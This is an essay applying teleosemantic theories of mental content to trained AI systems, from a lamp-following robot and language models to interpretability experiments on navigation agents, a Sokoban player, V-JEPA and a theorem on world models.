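On Millikan's theory, the content of the frog's visual signal is food. The frog's tongue and stomach are the signal's consumers, and only specks that were food helped them do their job, so a frog that snaps at a pellet is in error. Neander thinks the content is the visible features of size, shape and motion. She argues that a healthy frog's visual system is working properly when the frog snaps at a pellet, and that scientists explain how the system works by those features rather than by nutrition. She draws on experiments in which damage to one part of a toad's brain makes it snap at almost anything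 that moves, including large objects that a healthy toad would avoid. On her account, these toads misrepresent what they see, unlike the healthy frog that snaps at a pellet.

Neander also has to explain why the state does not represent the shadow on the frog's retina, which is an even closer cause. She answers that the system evolved to respond to the shadow as a means of responding to the object, and not the other way round.

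Shea's account seems to favour food as the content, because the correlation with food most directly explains how snapping fed the frog. Dretske would not count an inborn response as belief, and he doubted whether very simple detectors have any definite content. In *Misrepresentation* (1986) he discussed bacteria whose internal magnets lead them down to water low in oxygen. Oxygen is poisonous to them, and someone holding a bar magnet nearby can kill them by drawing them into oxygen-rich water. But one can always say that the internal magnets detect the local magnetic field, and that they detected it correctly. Dretske thought that a system can rule out this reading only if it has several ways of detecting the same thing and can learn new ones, because then no single cue is present every time it responds.

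Coelho Mollo and Millière think that once we treat these theories as scientific explanations, it is misguided to worry about exactly which content a state has. That is reasonable if the aim is to explain how frogs feed themselves. But the theories were also supposed to determine when a state is wrong, and they give different answers for a frog that snaps at a pellet.

### The robot's lamp detector

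None of these philosophers discussed the lamp-following robot, but their theories are definite enough to apply to it. When the lamp is on the left, a pattern of activity occurs that makes the robot turn left. The example here is this pattern when someone has moved the lamp away from the dock.

| Theory | What the pattern represents | Is following the moved lamp an error? |
|---|---|---|
| Dretske | The dock on the left, if the robot has several cues for it | Only if the robot has several cues |
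| Millikan | The dock on the left | Yes |
| Neander | The lamp on the left | No |
| Shea | The dock on the left | Yes |

For Millikan, the consumer is the part of the network that drives the motors. Turning left led to reward only when the dock was on the left. She also thinks simple states like this one describe and command at once, so the pattern would mean both "dock on the left" and "turn left". On Shea's account, the robot's task is to reach the dock, which it does robustly from anywhere in the room. The pattern's correlation with the lamp explains this success only because the lamp was at the dock. On Neander's theory, the pattern cannot represent the dock, because the dock emits no light and so cannot cause the pattern. The robot would misrepresent if a damaged sensor produced the pattern in the dark, but not if it followed a real lamp to the wrong place.

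Dretske's theory gives the least definite answer. Training connected the pattern to the motors because the pattern indicated the dock's direction, much as learning connected the jay's brain state to avoidance. But light is the robot's only cue, so we could just as well say that the robot detects light and that it detected the light correctly. If the dock also hummed, and the robot had learned to approach it by sound when the lamp was off, the same pattern might respond to both cues, and the dock would be the obvious thing they have in common.

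None of the theories supports the content "charging here". The training program rewarded the robot for rolling onto the dock, whether or not current flowed. Training would have produced the same network even if the charger had been unplugged throughout.

Someone may object that the meaning still comes from the designers, as it did with the drinks machine, because they chose the reward. However, a shepherd also chooses which dogs to breed, and few people would conclude that a sheepdog's perceptions are about sheep only because the shepherd thinks so. The shepherd's preferences helped to cause the dog's abilities, but the shepherd does not have to interpret the dog's perceptions. Similarly, the robot's past training would be the same if new owners bought it as an ornament, whereas new owners of the drinks machine could change what counted as a mistake for it. The comparison is limited because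 a sheepdog also inherits functions that no shepherd chose, while all the robot's functions come from the designers' choice of reward.

### Swampman and copied weights

If content depends on history, something with no history has no content. Davidson described the standard test case in *Knowing One's Own Mind* (1987), although he was not writing about teleosemantics. He imagines that lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp while he stands nearby, destroying his body and, by coincidence, turning the tree into an exact physical copy of him. The copy, Swampman, walks to Davidson's house, greets his friends and seems to write philosophy. Davidson denied that it would have any thoughts, since it had never learned what its words stand for.

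Teleosemantics implies that when Swampman, a physical duplicate of Davidson, steps around a puddle, nothing in his brain represents the puddle, because selection and learning did not shape any part of him. Many people find this unacceptable, but Millikan and Neander accept it. Neander points out that on the historical view Swampman's heart has no function either. The result is less drastic on Shea's theory, because Swampman's states begin to acquire functions once he starts to learn from his successes and failures, or once his behaviour starts to keep him alive.

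Coelho Mollo and Millière apply the example to language models. In their version, a program sets a new network's weights at random, and by coincidence they exactly match those of a trained chatbot. The two networks would give the same answers, but Coelho Mollo and Millière hold that the random network's states would refer to nothing. Brief further training could begin to change this.

Copied weights are a different and much more common case. Suppose engineers train one robot to find the dock and copy its weights into a thousand others. The new robots have never been in the training room, but they have these weights because the weights led the first robot to the dock. On Millikan's theory, copying passes on functions as biological reproduction does, so the pattern means "dock on the left" in every new robot from the moment it is switched on.

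The copies are less likely to count as having beliefs under Dretske's theory, which requires that what a state indicated explain why it controls movement in that individual. In the copies, the state controls movement because an engineer installed a file, so they would be like animals acting on instinct. If we apply this strictly, a robot that has learned to find the dock and is then restored from a backup after a disk failure goes from having beliefs to having none, though it drives exactly as before. This suggests that, for machines at least, the history that matters is that of the weights rather than the individual body.

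That solution runs into a problem when engineers train the robot in simulation, which they often do because a simulated robot can crash thousands of times without breaking. If the weights came from a simulated room, they persisted because they led to simulated docks. A strict historical theory then seems to imply that the real robot's states are about something inside a computer. One could answer that the weights were selected for exploiting a spatial relation that real and simulated rooms share. Or one could say that the states come to be about real docks later, when engineers keep the versions that work in real rooms and discard the rest.

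### Whether gradient descent is selection

In trial-and-error learning, an animal tries various movements and repeats those that paid off. Gradient descent, the usual way to train a neural network, does not compare rival versions of the network. For each connection, the program calculates how a slight change in the weight would affect the error, and it then adjusts all the weights together. For a connection from unit *i* to unit *j*, the change in weight is

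Δw = −η · aᵢ · δⱼ

where aᵢ is the activity of unit *i*, δⱼ is the rate at which the error rises as the input to unit *j* rises, and η is a small number that sets the size of the step.

In *What Biological Functions Are and Why They Matter* (2019), Justin Garson argues that a trait has a function only if it was copied or retained more than others in a population because of what it did. A training program makes one version of a network and alters it, so it is unclear what the population would be.

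But the formula does make each change in a connection's weight depend on what the connection did. If unit *i* was inactive, aᵢ is zero and the weight stays the same. If its activity was 0.8, δⱼ is 0.5 and η is 0.1, the weight falls by 0.04, because a lower weight would have made the error smaller. Over many examples, connections that help reduce the error grow or keep their strength. Teleosemantics needs this sort of explanation, in which a state persists because of its effects, even if it did not have to compete with alternatives.

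Training by reward is closer to ordinary selection. From the same spot, the robot sometimes turns left and sometimes right. A simple version of the method changes each weight by

Δw = η · (R − b) · ∂ log p / ∂w

where R is the reward that followed, b is the average reward, and p is the probability that the network had given to the movement the robot made. Movements that lead to more reward than average become more likely, rather as successful draws add balls to the urns in Skyrms's game. Here there are real alternatives, and their actual results decide between them.

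Neither method gives a function to everything inside a trained network. Some patterns may survive only because they do no harm, or because they accompany others that help. So to show that a pattern has the function of tracking the dock, a researcher must show that it correlates with the dock and that it contributed to success because of that correlation. Success for the robot meant arriving somewhere, but a language model's training measures success on text, which makes the outcome much harder to judge.

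### The Vector Grounding Problem

The best-developed case for reference in language models is *The Vector Grounding Problem*, whose final version appeared in February 2026. Coelho Mollo and Millière separate five things that people call grounding:

- Referential grounding connects a representation to what it is about, such as "dog" to dogs.
- Sensorimotor grounding connects it to sensory or motor representations, such as a mental image of a dog.
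- Relational grounding connects it to other words, such as "pet" and "furry".
- Communicative grounding is what speakers do to make sure that they are using a word in the same way.
- Epistemic grounding connects it to stored information, such as a database of facts about dogs.

They argue that only referential grounding solves the problem, because their objection to adding a camera applies to every other kind of grounding. They allow a possible exception for words like "and", whose meaning may consist entirely in the inferences they permit.

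Their account of referential grounding combines ideas from the theories of Neander, Millikan and Shea. An internal state refers to something if it meets two conditions:

1. It carries information about that thing through some causal chain, which may be long and indirect.
2. Selection or learning has given it the function of carrying that information.

On the causal condition, they point out that people wrote the training text while dealing with the world, so regularities in the world left traces in the text. Most of us have never been near enriched uranium, but we can still think about it because we learned of it from others. A language model extends the same kind of causal chain. Jumbly Grindrod, in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024), agrees that such indirect connections are no different in principle from many of our own.

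Harnad disagrees. In *Vector Grounding?* (2023), a reply to the abstract of the first version, he estimates that a learner could learn the rest of a dictionary from about a thousand words, but those words must be directly connected to things the learner can recognise and handle. A blind person can learn about colours from sighted people by drawing on other experience, which a system trained only on text does not have.

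Coelho Mollo and Millière concede that language models differ substantially from biological systems because they depend completely on human intermediaries. Still, Harnad's requirement does not remove the need for a theory of function. The lamp-following robot can recognise the lamp and drive up to it, but this ability alone does not settle whether its state is about the lamp or the dock.

### From predicting text to tracking the world

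Coelho Mollo and Millière consider the requirement of a selection history harder to meet. A model's immediate function is to predict the next token, and it can succeed or fail at that without any reference to the world. They argue that its internal states may also have functions that do depend on the world. Their clearest example is training on human preferences. Suppose raters choose the more accurate answer in each pair, and a program then makes the chosen answers more likely. If an internal state helps the model give accurate answers about uranium, this training strengthens it for that reason. The state then has the function of carrying information about uranium, and it can fail at that function, as when the model confidently states something false.

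Grindrod objects that it would be odd if fine-tuning, a relatively marginal procedure, gave models intentionality, since they are already impressive before it. Coelho Mollo and Millière answer that being impressive is irrelevant, because a complicated system can lack states that refer even though a simple animal can have them.

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue, more tentatively, that prediction alone is sometimes enough to ground meaning. The network Othello-GPT learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello from lists of moves. Many sequences of moves lead to the same position, so tracking the position is more efficient than memorising the sequences. Researchers found a pattern of activity in the network for the state of each square. When they altered the pattern for a square, the network's predictions changed to fit the altered board. These patterns seem to have persisted through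 training because they tracked the board, which would make tracking the board their function. But Othello has strict rules and few kinds of object, and Coelho Mollo and Millière expect such results only in limited parts of what a general language model learns.

Other philosophers also rely on such findings. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024), Simon Goldstein and Benjamin Levinstein argue that, according to the leading theories of content, there is strong evidence that language models represent the world. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) is more cautious. It argues that a structural match between a model's states and the world is not enough by itself for representation, but treats it as a real possibility that some models trained only on text do represent the world. This fits Shea's theory, on which a structural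 match counts only if the system exploits it to perform its task.

Coelho Mollo and Millière hold that neither multimodality, the ability to process images or sound as well as text, nor embodiment is necessary or sufficient for reference, which fits the view that reference depends on a system's history. For example, CLIP, a model trained to match images with their captions, links words to pictures. But its training measured success only by correct matches, and they doubt that this gave its states the function of tracking anything beyond the images and captions. Similarly, a language model that sends commands to a separate robot controller does not gain any new ability to refer when the robot moves.

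In their summary, Coelho Mollo and Millière treat newer robot systems differently. These vision-language-action models learn from images, text, joint positions and records of movements. They argue that at least some of the models' states persist because they help to bring about a result in the world. However, training could favour a state because it helped to reproduce a recorded movement. It would then be unclear whether the state's function concerns an object in the world, such as a cup on a table, or the recording. The lamp-following robot is a clearer case because it earned a reward only for arriving at the dock.

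They also suggest that a network's states may have "alien" contents that match no human concept. If so, translating a state as "uranium" or "dock" might be only approximate, even where the state does represent something.

### Truth, or what raters believe

*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, accepts teleosemantics as the test but disputes the result, arguing that language models have trouble meeting the theory's requirement of a selection history. The states of a pre-trained model represent which words occur together, and fine-tuning redirects them towards the beliefs people express in text and in their ratings of a model's answers.

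Ratings follow truth only as far as the raters know it. Suppose that most raters think lightning never strikes the same place twice. A model that correctly denies this gets poor ratings, and training weakens whatever produced the denial. *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (2024) similarly observes that language models have access to truths about the world only through the people who provide text and feedback, and that people can easily distort these truths. Ruyant, in *What do Large Language Models Represent?*, concludes that a model represents a class of appropriate texts, which its makers construct, and does not directly represent the world.

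The raters' beliefs differ in an important way from the frog's dark specks, because truth contributes to the reward only by influencing belief, whereas food keeps the frog alive whatever anyone believes. A defender might compare the two to argue that perhaps a model's states could respond to signs of approval and still represent the facts, just as the frog's state responds to specks but, on Millikan's theory, represents food. But a pellet never nourished a frog, however much it looked like a fly, while a false answer that the raters believe receives the same reward as a true one.

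This does not prove that the states represent only beliefs. True beliefs depend on the facts, so a model that tracked the facts might predict the ratings better across many questions than one that had to learn each opinion separately. On Shea's theory, we would have to find out which correlation explains the model's success. It could be the correlation with chemical facts in one area and with popular opinion in another.

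The objection also applies less well to training without raters. When developers train models to write programs, a computer can run each program and reward the model if the program passes a set of tests. People still wrote the tests, but the reward depends on what the program does, not on whether an expert believes it works. This makes it more plausible that some of the model's states are about the behaviour of programs, though not that they are about dogs or uranium.

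*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* adds that, at least in the case of understanding, a system can deal competently with the world without having states that are about it. If so, a system's good answers about uranium are not in themselves evidence that it refers to uranium.

### Whether the theory transfers from organisms

Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, questions whether teleosemantics applies to language models. He grants that gradient descent is a real form of selection and that models carry traces of the world, but he asks what gradient descent selects for. A frog's visual states persisted because they helped frogs eat, whereas a model's states persisted because they helped it produce suitable text. Raters apply standards of truth, but their judgements rest on their own contact with the world, and the model has that contact only through them.

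In Cojocariu's view, three things that occur together in an animal are separate in a language model. The animal was selected in the world it represents, its own history sets the standard of success, and success means staying alive. A model is trained on text, raters set its standard, and success means producing language. He thinks teleosemantics always depended on animals already being in contact with their surroundings, and that nobody had to state this condition because every example met it.

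Cojocariu illustrates a language model's lack of contact with the world by imagining settlers who take one to Mars. The settlers gradually change how they use "outside", "heavy" and "storm", because on Mars the outside is deadly, gravity is weaker and storms bring dust instead of rain. The model keeps recommending a step outside for fresh air until someone trains it on text the settlers have written. Cojocariu concludes that the model's states vary with text about a world rather than with the world itself.

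The example shows that the model is out of date, but something out of date can still be about the world. If the council demolishes a bridge, an old map of the town is wrong about the town because the map does not change. A person who has read about a distant city is in the same position until someone brings news. Cojocariu could answer that people made the map and can read it, and that the reader has had other contact with cities. That answer would bring his argument close to Harnad's and leave open how much direct contact a system needs and whether each of its states needs it.

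He also contrasts causal contact with causal ancestry. The frog's cells stop firing if the fly disappears, whereas past fires helped shape a model's weights, but no fire needs to be present when the model processes the word "fire". Detecting something does differ in this way from thinking about it in its absence. But people do both, so a theory that allowed only detection would exclude most human thought.

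The lamp-following robot avoids much of this criticism. It was trained in the room, light from the lamp controls its states as it drives, and its reward depended on its position, not on anyone's opinion of a text. It still fails Cojocariu's last requirement, that the relevant functions arise from an organism's bodily situation, in which mistakes risk death.

That limit is hard to apply to learned behaviour. A rat will learn to press a lever for water sweetened with saccharin, which contains no usable energy, and a rat that presses the wrong lever is in no danger. If the rat's brain state still represents the right lever, a function acquired by learning need not contribute to survival each time. Cojocariu could reply that rats like sweet things only because sugar kept their ancestors alive. The robot's reward has no such evolutionary history, since it began as a number in the designers' program.

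## Whether agents trained without language represent their surroundings

According to functional theories of content, a pattern of activity in the lamp-following robot represents the dock only if it correlates with the dock and training kept it because of that correlation. Experiments can help show whether trained networks contain such states. The most useful experiments here study networks that learned from movement, games or video, because those networks could not have picked up a writer's meanings from text.

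### Readout, control and error

The philosopher Jacqueline Harding (2023) proposed three criteria for deciding whether activity in a network represents some property of the world. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) summarises them as information, use and misrepresentation. As tests, they give three grades of evidence:

1. Readout: a probe can recover the property from the network's activity. Probes are usually small classifiers that researchers train for the purpose.
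2. Control: when researchers alter the activity, the system behaves as if the property had changed.
3. Error: the activity is sometimes wrong about the property, and this explains some of the system's failures.

Readout is the easiest to get, because even a network with random weights passes on much of its input, so a probe can recover a good deal from a network that has learned nothing. A network may also learn to extract information that it never uses. *Use and usability* (2026) makes this point about brains, arguing that if activity in one area doesn't influence any other, it plays no part in the organism's behaviour, and we have little reason to call it a representation even if an experimenter can easily decode it.

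Control shows that the information has an effect, but the philosopher William Ramsey also required a state to function in a way that only a representation could. In *Representation Reconsidered* (2007), he pointed out that a gun's firing pin responds reliably to the trigger and makes the gun fire, yet nobody thinks the pin represents the trigger, since it only passes on a cause. A unit in the robot that is active when light comes from the left, and that makes the robot turn left, could pass the test of control in the same way. A map meets Ramsey's requirement because its parts correspond to parts of the world and a system can consult it instead of the world, for instance to compare two routes before taking either.

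What counts as an error depends partly on the theory of function, and such theories disagree even about whether a frog that snaps at a pellet is mistaken. *Representation in large language models* (2025) drops the requirement that a representation can be wrong, arguing that neither representation nor misrepresentation explains a success or failure on its own. But a state that could never be wrong would not be a representation in the sense that matters for the robot. Even in neuroscience, researchers rarely have every kind of evidence for a representation, and *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience* (2024) found that strong evidence comes only from combining studies.

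### Maps in the memories of blind agents

Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023), in *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, trained agents to navigate simulated copies of real houses. An agent received the coordinates of its goal relative to its starting point, and after each step it sensed only how far it had moved and turned. It earned reward for getting closer to the goal and for arriving. Its network had a general-purpose memory that carried information between steps, but no component designed for maps.

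The agent reached the goal 95.1% of the time in houses it had never entered. It scored 62.9% on path efficiency, which compares each successful route with the shortest possible one and counts failures as zero. A simple rule that heads for the goal and follows any wall in the way scored only 46%, even when given the better way round each wall. When the agent could remember only its latest observation, it almost never reached the goal. Its performance improved as its memory was extended, up to about a thousand steps, or 89 metres of travel.

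Although the agent had no sense of touch, a probe of its memory could detect with 98% accuracy whether it had just hit something. Ten of the memory's 3,072 units were enough for 96%. The researchers also trained a separate network to draw a floor plan from the agent's final memory. The overlap between the predicted and real open floor averaged 32.5%, compared with 12.5% using the memory of an untrained network that had followed the same route. Part of each plan came from what the drawing network had learned about typical houses. If the agent had followed one wall, for example, the drawing network tended to add a parallel wall to make a corridor.

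In a further experiment, the researchers copied an agent's final memory into a second agent and sent that agent on the same journey. The second agent cut out the detours and had a path efficiency of 85.0%, 22 points higher than the first agent's. An agent that started with a blank memory scored about 13 points lower than the second agent, so the 13-point gap is a fairer measure of what the memory contributed than the 22-point gap. The memory was equally useful for the journey back, which counts against the idea that it only recorded the first agent's movements.

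The maps clearly reach the grade of readout. The transplant also shows that changing the memory changes behaviour. But the researchers had trained the second agent to use memories of this kind, so the transplant shows only that an agent can navigate by the information, not that the first agent did. Adding a wall to an agent's memory and watching whether it steers around the empty space would test control, and error, more directly.

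The agents seem to remember what is useful for the journey. The researchers were less accurate at decoding where an agent had been when it had made a loop that led nowhere. They found no convincing evidence of maps in agents with a depth camera, and suspect that maps appear only when the task has no easier solution. An agent trained in a single house with fixed coordinates also found an easier solution, which was to memorise the shortest routes. It always succeeded in that house and always failed in others.

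### Plans in a Sokoban player

Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. It requires foresight because a bad push can make the puzzle unsolvable. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied an agent that had learned to play on an eight-by-eight board with four boxes. The agent was model-free, meaning it was given no separate component for predicting the effects of its moves. Its network did three rounds of computation before each move, and the agent solved more puzzles when it had extra time to compute before starting.

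The researchers trained probes to predict, for each square, the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Either answer could also be "never". Probes that received only the 32 numbers at the matching place in the network's memory did much better than probes that received the board itself. The decoded directions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

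These routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Sometimes the agent replaced a blocked direct route with a longer one, or reassigned boxes to different targets. When the researchers made the agent wait five steps, the plans they decoded became better predictions of what it then did.

The researchers then tried to change the agent's plans. They designed puzzles with a short and a long solution, and the agent normally took the short one. They added the probe's pattern for "never" to the squares on the short route and its pattern for the relevant direction to the start of the long route. They counted an attempt as successful only if the agent solved the puzzle the long way. For comparison, they added random patterns of similar strength.

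| What they changed | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's route, probe's patterns | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent's route, random patterns | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's route, probe's patterns | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's route, random patterns | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

The results with random patterns varied widely, but the overall difference is large, which is good evidence of control. It also meets much of Ramsey's demand. Unlike a firing pin, which does nothing until someone pulls the trigger, the agent's states concern pushes many moves away, and the agent can revise them before acting on them.

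It is harder to say whether these states can be false. The probes predict the agent's own future behaviour, so these states, like the lookout's lanterns, could be commands as easily as reports. A command the agent doesn't carry out is unfulfilled but not false. A clear error would be a plan that treats a blocked route as open and leaves the agent stuck. Bush and colleagues found flawed plans, and they report that changing plans also influenced the agent in puzzles it could not normally solve. This is some evidence that bad plans explain its failures, though it is weaker than their evidence that plans control its behaviour.

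### Surprise at impossible events

In *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025) adapted psychologists' tests of surprise in infants to V-JEPA, a network Meta trained to fill in hidden parts of videos. One part of V-JEPA turns the video into a more abstract code, and another predicts the code for the hidden parts rather than their pixels.

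To measure surprise, the researchers gave V-JEPA the beginning of a clip and compared the code it predicted for the next frames with the code for the actual frames. Each test used two nearly identical clips, one of them physically impossible. In one impossible clip, a ball rolls behind a screen and never reappears. V-JEPA passed if its prediction error was larger for the impossible clip. Random guessing would pass half the tests.

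It was right 98% of the time on one set of tests, 66% on another and 62% on a third. A network that predicted pixels and two multimodal language models did little better than an untrained network, although the language models were from 2024. For each model and property, the researchers chose the length of video before each prediction that gave the best score, so the results are the best each model could achieve.

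A smaller version of V-JEPA gave these results on the second set:

| Property | Trained | Untrained |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupported objects fall | 98.1% | 58.4% |
| Gravity | 74.9% | 55.3% |
| Hidden objects still exist | 70.7% | 54.1% |
| Objects move on continuous paths | 65.0% | 55.0% |
| Inertia | 62.0% | 54.3% |

The model did not clearly outperform untrained networks on collisions, solid objects passing through one another, or objects changing colour. On the third test set it did not clearly outperform them on gravity either, so we should hesitate to say that it understands gravity. Its expectations about hidden objects held up on all three sets. Garrido and colleagues conclude that this knowledge need not be innate, since a model trained on only 128 hours of unique video still scored above 70% on each property in the first set.

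These results are a form of readout, and a better one in that nobody trained a probe to look for hidden objects. They are also evidence that the model does more than relay its input, because no light from the ball reaches the camera while the ball is behind the screen. However, V-JEPA doesn't act, so there is no behaviour to control. Its predictions can be wrong, and the next frames show when they are, without anyone having to interpret the predictions. But the mistake could be about the code for the next frame rather than about the ball, because training compared one code with another.

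Garrido and colleagues suggest that a system may need to handle objects to learn how they interact. *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* (2025) also suggests that watching may not be enough.

### Learning from random movement

*Emergent Semantic Representations in World Models through Physical Interaction without Linguistic Supervision* (Fang, 2026) describes an agent that took random actions in a small, empty grid world for 100,000 steps, with no text, goal or reward. At each step, the agent received a view of a seven-by-seven patch of its surroundings. One network compressed the view into 32 numbers, and another used these numbers and the agent's action to predict the 32 numbers for the next step.

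Any spatial representations in this system could not be attributed to a reward that its designers had chosen. A probe identified with 64.7% accuracy which of four directions the agent was facing. Guessing would give 25%, but a probe on an untrained network reached 54.7%, so training added only ten percentage points. Fang also tested whether nearby positions had similar codes and found a weak correlation of 0.144, up from 0.029 before training.

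Fang then raised the weight of a term in the training objective that pushes every code towards the same standard distribution. The codes became identical, the accuracy for direction fell to 26.8%, and prediction failed. Fang takes this as evidence that both abilities depend on the geometry of the world. But identical codes contain no information, so both abilities would have failed whatever they depended on. Fang acknowledges that the manipulation is not specific to geometry.

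Even the setting that worked had problems. The average distance between codes shrank by 93% during training. The training error was the difference between a predicted code and the actual one, so making all the codes more alike would reduce it without making the predictions more informative. In a world with four rooms, the accuracy for direction never exceeded 30%. The agent had spent less than 3% of its steps outside the first room because it rarely got through a doorway by chance.

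Fang's evidence is therefore a modest case of readout. The agent moved at random whatever the networks computed, so changing their activity could not have altered its behaviour. A test for control would have to give the agent a task and let it use the codes to choose its movements.

### The theorem that general agents contain world models

Experiments on particular networks cannot show that every capable agent has a model of its surroundings. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, offer a proof that any agent does if it is good enough at a wide enough range of goals. By a world model they mean an estimate of the environment's transition probabilities. Each of these, called P here, is the probability that a certain action in a certain state will lead to a certain next state. The theorem assumes that:

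- the environment has a finite number of states, and the agent can always tell which one it is in;
- the agent has at least two possible actions, and P depends only on the current state and the action, and never changes;
- the agent can eventually get from any state to any other;
- the agent receives a goal consisting of up to *n* sub-goals in sequence, and its chance of achieving any such goal is at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent.

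The proof assumes nothing about the agent's internal workings or training. It relies on a way of working out P from the agent's choices. Suppose a robot sometimes slips when it drives up a ramp, and you want to know how often it reaches the top. You can give it goals and watch what it does, but you can't look inside it or count its successes.

1. Give the robot a choice of two goals, each involving ten attempts at the ramp. It achieves one goal if it reaches the top more than *r* times, and the other if it reaches the top at most *r* times.
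2. Arrange the goals so that its actions reveal which one it has chosen.
3. Start with *r* = 0 and increase it by one each time. The robot should first choose "more than *r*" and later switch to "at most *r*".
4. Note where it switches. The best possible robot switches at the median number of successes, which is close to ten times P.

If P is 0.7, the chance of more than six successes is 65%, and the chance of more than seven is 38%. The best possible robot therefore switches when *r* reaches 7. With more attempts, the switch would locate P more precisely. An imperfect robot may switch too early or too late, but Richens and colleagues prove that the error in the estimate P̂ is limited:

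|P̂ − P| ≤ √[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ]

With P = 0.7, δ = 0.1 and *n* = 50, the estimate is within 0.10 of the true value. With *n* = 5,000, it is within 0.01. The guarantee is much less useful for rare events. If P is 0.001 and *n* is 50, the error could be nearly seven times as large as P, so a competent agent can know almost nothing about unlikely outcomes.

Richens and colleagues tried a version of the method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, which violated the theorem's last assumption, but the recovered probabilities were still fairly accurate on average. They became more accurate as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

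Short-sighted agents are an exception. An agent whose goals concern only what happens immediately after its first action needs to know which action is best, but not how likely that action is to succeed. Richens and colleagues prove that such an agent's choices may reveal nothing about P, even if they are the best possible. The theorem also doesn't cover the lamp-following robot, because it only ever has one destination.

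The theorem proves less than the paper's title suggests. As Richens and colleagues acknowledge, it shows that a model exists in the agent's policy (its rule for choosing actions), but not that the agent uses it. It therefore guarantees readout but not control. An agent's choices might determine the transition probabilities without any state inside the agent standing for them. Similarly, a reader could reconstruct much of a railway network from a book that lists the quickest train journey between every pair of stations, even though the book contains no map and a traveller who looks up a journey doesn't use one.

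The conclusion also depends on a broad use of "world model". *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) still finds the term ambiguous and notes that even a policy can count as implicitly containing one. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to agents that cannot see the whole state of their environment. This makes the theorem more relevant to real robots, but leaves open whether such agents use the model.

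Richens and colleagues are in turn wary of experiments like the one on Sokoban. They argue that expecting an agent to act sensibly after someone alters its model comes close to assuming that it has a causal model. This is not a serious problem for the Sokoban experiment, because Bush and colleagues counted how often the agent followed the altered plan instead of assuming that it would. The agent did so much less often when they used random patterns.

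### Brooks and intelligence without representation

The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model. He built robots from layers that each connected sensing fairly directly to action. One layer might keep the robot from hitting things while another made it wander, and higher layers could override lower ones. The robots had no central map. A map takes effort to maintain and may be out of date, whereas a robot can usually look again to find out where the wall is.

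Despite the title of his paper *Intelligence without representation*, Brooks allowed "representations which are partial models of the world". He rejected the detailed world models of traditional AI and explicit representations of goals inside the machine. *Intelligence without Representation: A Historical Perspective* quotes a later article in which he calls the criticism that he rejected all representations "invalid".

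The navigation experiments fit this position quite well. The clearest maps came from agents that could not look again, and Wijmans and colleagues found no convincing maps in agents that could see. The lamp-following robot is more like the agents that could see. As long as the lamp is visible from anywhere in the room, the robot can reach the dock by turning towards the light, without remembering where anything is. Researchers who searched its network for a state that tracks the dock after someone moves the lamp would probably find nothing. They would have a better chance with a robot that had learned to find the dock when the lamp was often off.

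Richens and colleagues present their theorem as a reply to Brooks, since it implies that no agent can become general without learning a world model. The theorem does limit what a simple set of reactions can achieve, but Brooks's claim was mainly about how robots should work, which the theorem doesn't address. If a robot built from layers of reactions were good at enough long-term goals, its behaviour would encode the transition probabilities even if no part of the robot ever consulted them.

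### Grid cells and modelling choices

Some researchers have looked for representations by comparing networks with brains. A rat's brain contains grid cells, each of which is active when the rat is at any of many places that form a hexagonal grid across the floor. From 2018 onwards, several groups reported similar units in networks they had trained to keep track of position. These results alone do not show that every system that learns this task will represent space as a rat does.

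Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues (2022) tested this in *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience* by training a large number of networks with different settings. They found that whether grid-like units appeared depended more on the modellers' choices, such as how they encoded the positions the network had to output, than on the task. An earlier study, *Grid Cells Are Ubiquitous in Neural Networks* (2020), contains a similar result despite its title. Its networks developed hexagonal grids only when they learned slowly and the researchers strictly limited the size of each adjustment. With faster learning, the grids had four-sided cells.

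These results show that a resemblance to brain activity is weak evidence about what a network has learned from its surroundings, because the resemblance may come from the modellers' choices. The networks may still have represented their position, since a network can keep track of where it is without any grid-like units.

### Predicting orbits without the law of gravity

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, raise a more serious doubt. They trained a network to predict the positions of planets in simulated solar systems, and its predictions were accurate even for systems that were not in its training data. They compare this to the work of Kepler, who could predict the planets' positions from the geometry of their orbits. Newton later explained those orbits by a force, and could then work out much else.

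To see which stage the network had reached, Vafa and colleagues trained it briefly on a few examples of a new task, predicting the force on a planet. A network that already relied on Newton's law should generalise well from so few examples. This one predicted forces poorly, and the formula that best described its predictions made no physical sense and changed with the sample of solar systems. They conclude that the network had learned rules of thumb that worked for particular tasks.

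Their general method also applies to games. They create a new task by randomly labeling each game state 0 or 1, train the network on a few examples, and see how it labels the rest. If the network relies on the state of the game, two sequences of moves that lead to the same state should get the same label, and sequences that lead to different states should often get different labels. The second condition is needed because a network that gave everything the same label would satisfy the first.

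In Othello, the networks tended to group positions by which moves were legal next rather than by the arrangement of pieces. This is surprising but compatible with the finding that researchers could read and alter Othello-GPT's internal representation of the board. A network may use the board to work out the legal moves and still rely on the legal moves when it has to learn something new. Vafa and colleagues point out that a probe may recover several different descriptions of the world from the same activity, and cannot by itself show which one the network uses.

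*From Kepler to Newton* (2026) examines why the force of gravity did not emerge in a network even after training on 20 billion tokens of orbital data. It looks for the answer in the network's inductive biases, its built-in tendencies to learn some patterns more readily than others. On this view, accurate prediction does not by itself push a network towards the simplest underlying law.

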